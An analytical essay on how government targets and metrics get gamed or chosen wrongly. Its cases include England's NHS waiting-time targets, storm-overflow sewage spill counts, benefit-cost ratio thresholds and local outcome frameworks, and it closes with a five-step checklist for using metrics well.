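From 2001 the British government gave every National Health Service organisation in England a yearly star rating, based mainly on a few key targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public shaming and risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror".

The figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, which makes them a useful comparison. In March 2003, between 10% and 22% of the people on their waiting lists for hospital admission had waited more than a year, compared with almost nobody in England.

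Some of the improvement was false, and some of it harmed other patients. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were sure they could see them within four hours. Others drafted in extra staff for the weeks when the government was measuring performance. One hospital, like Holmström and Milgrom's teacher, moved its effort to the work that was measured. It met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

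Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, later worked out how the four-hour target affected patients' health. This was difficult because the target applied to every hospital in England and there were no good records from before it. In data on 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013, they saw that unusually many patients had left the department just before the four-hour mark. They used the pattern of waits much shorter or longer than four hours to estimate how long people would have waited without the target. They concluded that it had cut the average wait by 21 minutes for the patients it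 affected.

They used a similar method to estimate the effect on treatment and deaths. Hospitals admitted about 12% more of the affected patients than they otherwise would have, apparently often just to meet the target, and this raised the cost of inpatient care by about 5%. But 14% fewer of the affected patients died within 30 days. If the benefit lasted only a year, the target cost about $43,000 for each extra year of life. Deaths fell more among the patients whose waits fell most, but not among those whose chance of admission rose most, so the shorter waits probably saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

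The method assumes that the patients hospitals hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer. Gruber and colleagues found that the hurried patients were similar to the others in age and predicted risk of death, but had slightly worse past health. If that biased the result, the target saved more lives than they estimated. A study of patients inside emergency departments could still miss harm elsewhere, for example to someone at home waiting for an ambulance that was stuck outside a hospital.

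### Why the same kind of pressure had different results

A target is safer when the thing it measures is itself a cause of what the government wants. A shorter wait helps a patient with a heart attack even if the manager who arranged it cares only about the target, whereas a higher test score does nothing for a pupil whose teacher filled in the answers.

How easily people can fake the number also matters. By 2011 hospital computers tracked every patient's wait, and Gruber and colleagues thought staff had misrecorded fewer than 1% of waiting times. In Chicago, cheating was about 50% more likely in classes where teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

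Finally, officials have to find the extra effort somewhere. The emergency departments got some of it by spending more, while the eye clinic diverted it from patients who could not safely wait. These differences fit the three cases well, but three cases are too few to establish a general rule.

### Gaming a target and having the wrong one

Suppose a council tells its planning office to decide 90% of applications within eight weeks. The office could meet the target by persuading applicants with difficult cases to withdraw and apply again, which restarts the clock. An auditor could discover this and stop it. But if the office met the target honestly, by working faster, residents might still object that they would rather wait twelve weeks for decisions that take the neighbours' views seriously, and that nobody asked them before the council chose speed. An audit wouldn't resolve that objection,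 because the office's figures would be correct.

Gaming a target and setting one whose aim nobody has argued for are both failures, but better measurement helps only with gaming. The other failure calls for an argument about the aim. To limit gaming, Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, visits by inspectors, and some uncertainty about what the inspectors will check, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Jacob and Levitt likewise think that ordinary safeguards could prevent most of the cheating they found, at little cost.

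To tell which failure they face, officials can imagine that the metric captures the stated aim perfectly and that nobody can cheat. If the complaints would then stop, the officials need a better metric or better checks. If people would still complain, they disagree with the aim. Commissioning a better metric is tempting even then, because it is easier than reopening a political argument.

Leek (2026), in *There's No Such Thing as Society in the Objective Function*, looks for unexamined aims in the laws that govern Britain's privatised utilities. Leek classified the regulators' legal duties by what they protect. In the original laws, only 2 of the 18 primary duties concerned the environment, safety or vulnerable customers, and the rest concerned matters such as prices, competition and company finances. The count is now 6 of 21. A water regulator could perform its financial duties perfectly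 while the rivers got dirtier. Parliament gave the job of protecting rivers to other bodies, so this doesn't prove that it forgot about them. But low bills and clean rivers can conflict, and few voters know that the ranking of a regulator's duties affects whether bills or rivers take priority.

### Sewage spills and the weather

In many English towns the same sewers carry rainwater and waste from homes. When heavy rain fills them, storm overflows release the mixture into rivers and the sea so that it doesn't back up into houses. Monitors record when each overflow spills and for how long.

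The Environment Agency's *Fewer and shorter storm overflow spills in 2025, new monitoring data shows* (2026) reported 291,492 spills, 35% fewer than the year before. The average per overflow fell from 31.8 to 20.5. The agency acknowledged that much of the improvement came from unusually dry weather after a very wet 2024. The agency's earlier *Storm overflow spill data shows performance is totally unacceptable* (2023) reported that the average fell from 29 in 2021 to 23 in 2022, largely because 2022 was dry. By 2024 the average was higher than in either year.

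The Rivers Trust's *Reduction in sewage discharges must not be misidentified as progress* (2026) found that only 79 overflows, about 0.5% of those in England, had received improvements required by regulators in 2025. Thames Water reported no improvements to its overflows, but they spilled 60% less often than in 2024, and its region had nearly 35% less rain.

Water UK, the industry's trade body, replied in *Have water companies really reduced storm overflow spills?* (2026) that companies deserve some of the credit. Loveday gives one of its examples in The Water Report. United Utilities, which serves the north-west, improved 400 overflows and cut spills by 22%, though rainfall in its region was 101% of the historical average. This is better evidence than the national total, but rainfall should be compared with the region's 2024 figure. If that year was much wetter than average, some of the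 22% reduction was also due to the weather.

Adjusting the spill count for rainfall would help. Suppose an overflow spills 30 times in a year with 1,000 millimetres of rain and 20 times in a year with 700 millimetres. The count falls by a third, but spills per 100 millimetres of rain fall only from 3 to 2.86, or about 5%. A serious adjustment would also allow for sudden downpours, which fill sewers faster than the same amount of drizzle. Even a rough one would make it harder for ministers to take credit for a fall caused by dry weather, and would be fairer to water companies in wet years. Defra's *Reed: Sewage spill data a "disgrace"* (2025) quotes the environment secretary, Steve Reed, calling the figures for the wet year of 2024 "disgraceful".

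The adjusted count would still leave out how much sewage each overflow released and what harm it did. To improve on it, the government would have to say what it wants for the rivers. Swimmers care most about bacteria where they swim, anglers care about oxygen for the fish, and some people object to any untreated sewage in a river, harmful or not. Each group would want different overflows repaired first. With better monitors, the government could learn how to serve any of these groups, but it would still have to choose which to put first.

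### Benefit-cost ratios as pass marks

A ratio that officials calculate to inform a decision can become a target. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), a progress report published a year after the review, lists "continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios" among the six problems the review found in British appraisal. One form of this over-emphasis is using the ratio as a pass mark and rejecting any proposal that falls below some figure, such as two.

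Suppose a city uses that pass mark. A bus link would cost £10 million and bring £19 million of benefits. It would also let people on an isolated estate get to a hospital, but nobody has priced that benefit. A wider road would cost the same and bring £21 million of benefits. Only the road passes, whatever the city wanted its transport policy to achieve. The pass mark also gives supporters of the bus link a reason to find another £1 million of benefits. If enough people do this, forecast ratios will cluster just above two, as hospital waits clustered just below four hours.

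The February 2026 edition of the Green Book tells officials not to use such thresholds, and says a proposal with a ratio below one can still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price. The most important change is that officials may use ratios to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, but not proposals with different objectives. A ratio can show which of two bus routes is better value, but a high ratio for a road is not a reason to abandon the aim of improving access to hospitals.

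The new rules let a minister defend a favourite scheme that has a poor ratio by pointing to benefits that nobody can check. HM Treasury says proposals with low ratios should face rigorous scrutiny, and the government has begun to publish the business cases for major projects. Publication is probably the stronger safeguard, because it lets people outside government judge whether the unpriced benefits are believable.

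### Counting results and counting tools

England's councils now face a broader set of measures. The *Local Outcomes Framework* (2026), published by MHCLG, the ministry responsible for local government, covers 16 areas, including housing supply, homelessness, social care and child poverty. The ministry is attaching fewer conditions to its grants and says it wants to focus on results instead of micromanaging councils. It will publish the figures in one place. It promises to act where results are poor, starting with a conversation with local leaders.

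Results are closer to the aim than activities are, but officials have less control over them. A council can decide how many homeless families its staff help, but the number of families who become homeless also depends on rents and national benefits, which the council does not set. The ministry calls two of the areas, child poverty and economic prosperity, "contextual", presumably for this reason. The framework is also based on national priorities, while councils answer to local voters, who may rank the 16 areas differently or care more about something else.

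Activities are easier to count, but the count may mean very little. American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, point out that such totals don't show whether anyone gets a better service. The list still helps people see where the government uses AI, and it would be a bad proxy only if officials treated a longer list as an achievement.

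Sidhu and Merluzzi would prefer to measure shorter waits, faster approvals and fewer wrongful refusals. In Wisconsin, for example, a state department used AI to speed up licences for nurses, contractors and other workers. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and workers earned an estimated $54 million more because they could start sooner. These measures are much closer to what the public wants, but licences may have risen because more people applied, and a department can also issue more by checking applicants less carefully. Anyone using the number of licences as a target would also want to track complaints about newly licensed workers.

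Sidhu and Merluzzi also write that if a system catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off people who are entitled to benefits, it "has failed". That is too strict, because every system, including one run by caseworkers, makes some mistakes. Deciding how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to stop a given amount of fraud is the kind of value judgement that Amsterdam had to make about Smart Check.

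### The case for numbers

Governments that give up numbers have to rely on somebody's judgement, which others may have good reason to distrust. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt strict numerical rules because they are under attack. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its projects, and it responded with increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers, who belonged to a respected elite, also made calculations but could rely more on their own discretion.

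On this account, a numerical rule limits arbitrary power. An engineer who must apply the same published formula to every river finds it harder to favour a senator's home district, and people who lose out can check the calculations. Porter did not think this made the results neutral. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and that description fits a pass mark.

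Numbers can also expose neglect. Gruber and colleagues quote a nurse who remembered that, before England had its four-hour target, patients lay on trolleys for 12 hours. She would leave at eight in the evening and find some of them still there in the morning. Doctors and managers presumably cared about patients then too, but no one was held accountable for the long waits.

Canada now has a campaign for more measurement. *You Can't Build State Capacity Without Measuring Productivity, Value For Money* (2026), published by the Institute for Research on Public Policy, is by Benoît Robidoux, who served on a government working group on the subject. Statistics Canada used to measure what the public sector produced by what it spent. Suppose a passport office issues 100,000 passports for $10 million one year and the same number for $12 million the next, with no change in prices. By that method, its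 output has risen by 20%, although the public has received nothing extra. Such a measure can't show whether an office is becoming more or less productive, and in December 2025 Statistics Canada stopped publishing its productivity figures for the public sector.

Robidoux wants departments to count what they provide, such as passports processed or inspections carried out, and to report how often they meet their promised service standards. He accepts that this won't work for everything the federal government does, and he separates efficiency from effectiveness, which is whether a programme achieves what it is meant to. This is a sensible place to start, because nearly everyone agrees on what a passport office is for, and counting passports and measuring waiting times leaves out little that matters. A count of inspections leaves out more, because inspectors can raise it by making each inspection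 less thorough.

### When the score replaces the value

In "Value Capture" (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a danger that remains even when nobody games the number. People or institutions whose values are rich and hard to put into words may encounter a simple version of them, usually a score, and gradually begin to use the score instead. For example, someone takes up exercise for their health and ends up caring about the step count on their watch.

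One of Nguyen's examples is the ranking of American law schools. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, and schools pursued different goals, such as research or training lawyers to serve the poor. Since a magazine began to rank the schools, many applicants have just tried to get into the highest-ranked one that will take them. They may be happy with the result, but they have skipped the step of asking what they value. An auditor would not detect this, because the applicants aren't cheating.

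Drawing on Porter, Nguyen argues that a number can mean much the same to a minister as to people on a hospital ward because the details that only those on the ward would understand have been removed. This is also why the number can work as a check on power. Alexandrova's objection to master numbers is similar, but Nguyen's argument applies to any score that people find easier to use than their own values.

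The experience of English emergency departments suggests that Nguyen's worry is reasonable but not decisive. A medical student quoted by Gruber and colleagues complained that staff no longer identified patients by name or condition but by how long they had been there. That sounds like value capture, yet the waiting-time target seems to have saved lives. Hospitals that had lost sight of the reason for the target could still do good as long as patients needed a shorter wait. But staff who think only about waiting times may not notice when patients need something else.

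### A checklist

A government can keep the advantages of a number and still remember what it is for. Five steps would help, and sewage is a good example because companies plan to spend £10.2 billion on upgrading storm overflows:

1. Write down the aim in ordinary words before choosing a metric. "Rivers that are safe to swim in" and "rivers where fish thrive" are different aims, and "fewer spills" is neither.
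2. Say what the metric omits. A count of spills leaves out the amount of sewage, the harm it does and pollution from farms, and it goes up and down with the rain. These omissions should appear beside the figure every time the government publishes it.
3. Pair it with a counter-metric, a second number that gets worse if officials improve the first in a harmful way. A company could reduce spills by holding more sewage in the pipes, so the government should also publish how many homes sewers flood.
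4. Keep room for judgement. A company might do more good by repairing one overflow above a popular bathing place than five that spill more often in remote streams. It should be able to do so and miss its target, provided that it publishes its reasons and an independent inspector agrees with them.
5. Set a date to review the aim itself. The current five-year investment period for water companies ends in March 2030. Before the next one begins, ministers should ask the public whether cleaner rivers are worth the higher bills, and which rivers should come first, as well as whether the number of spills has fallen.
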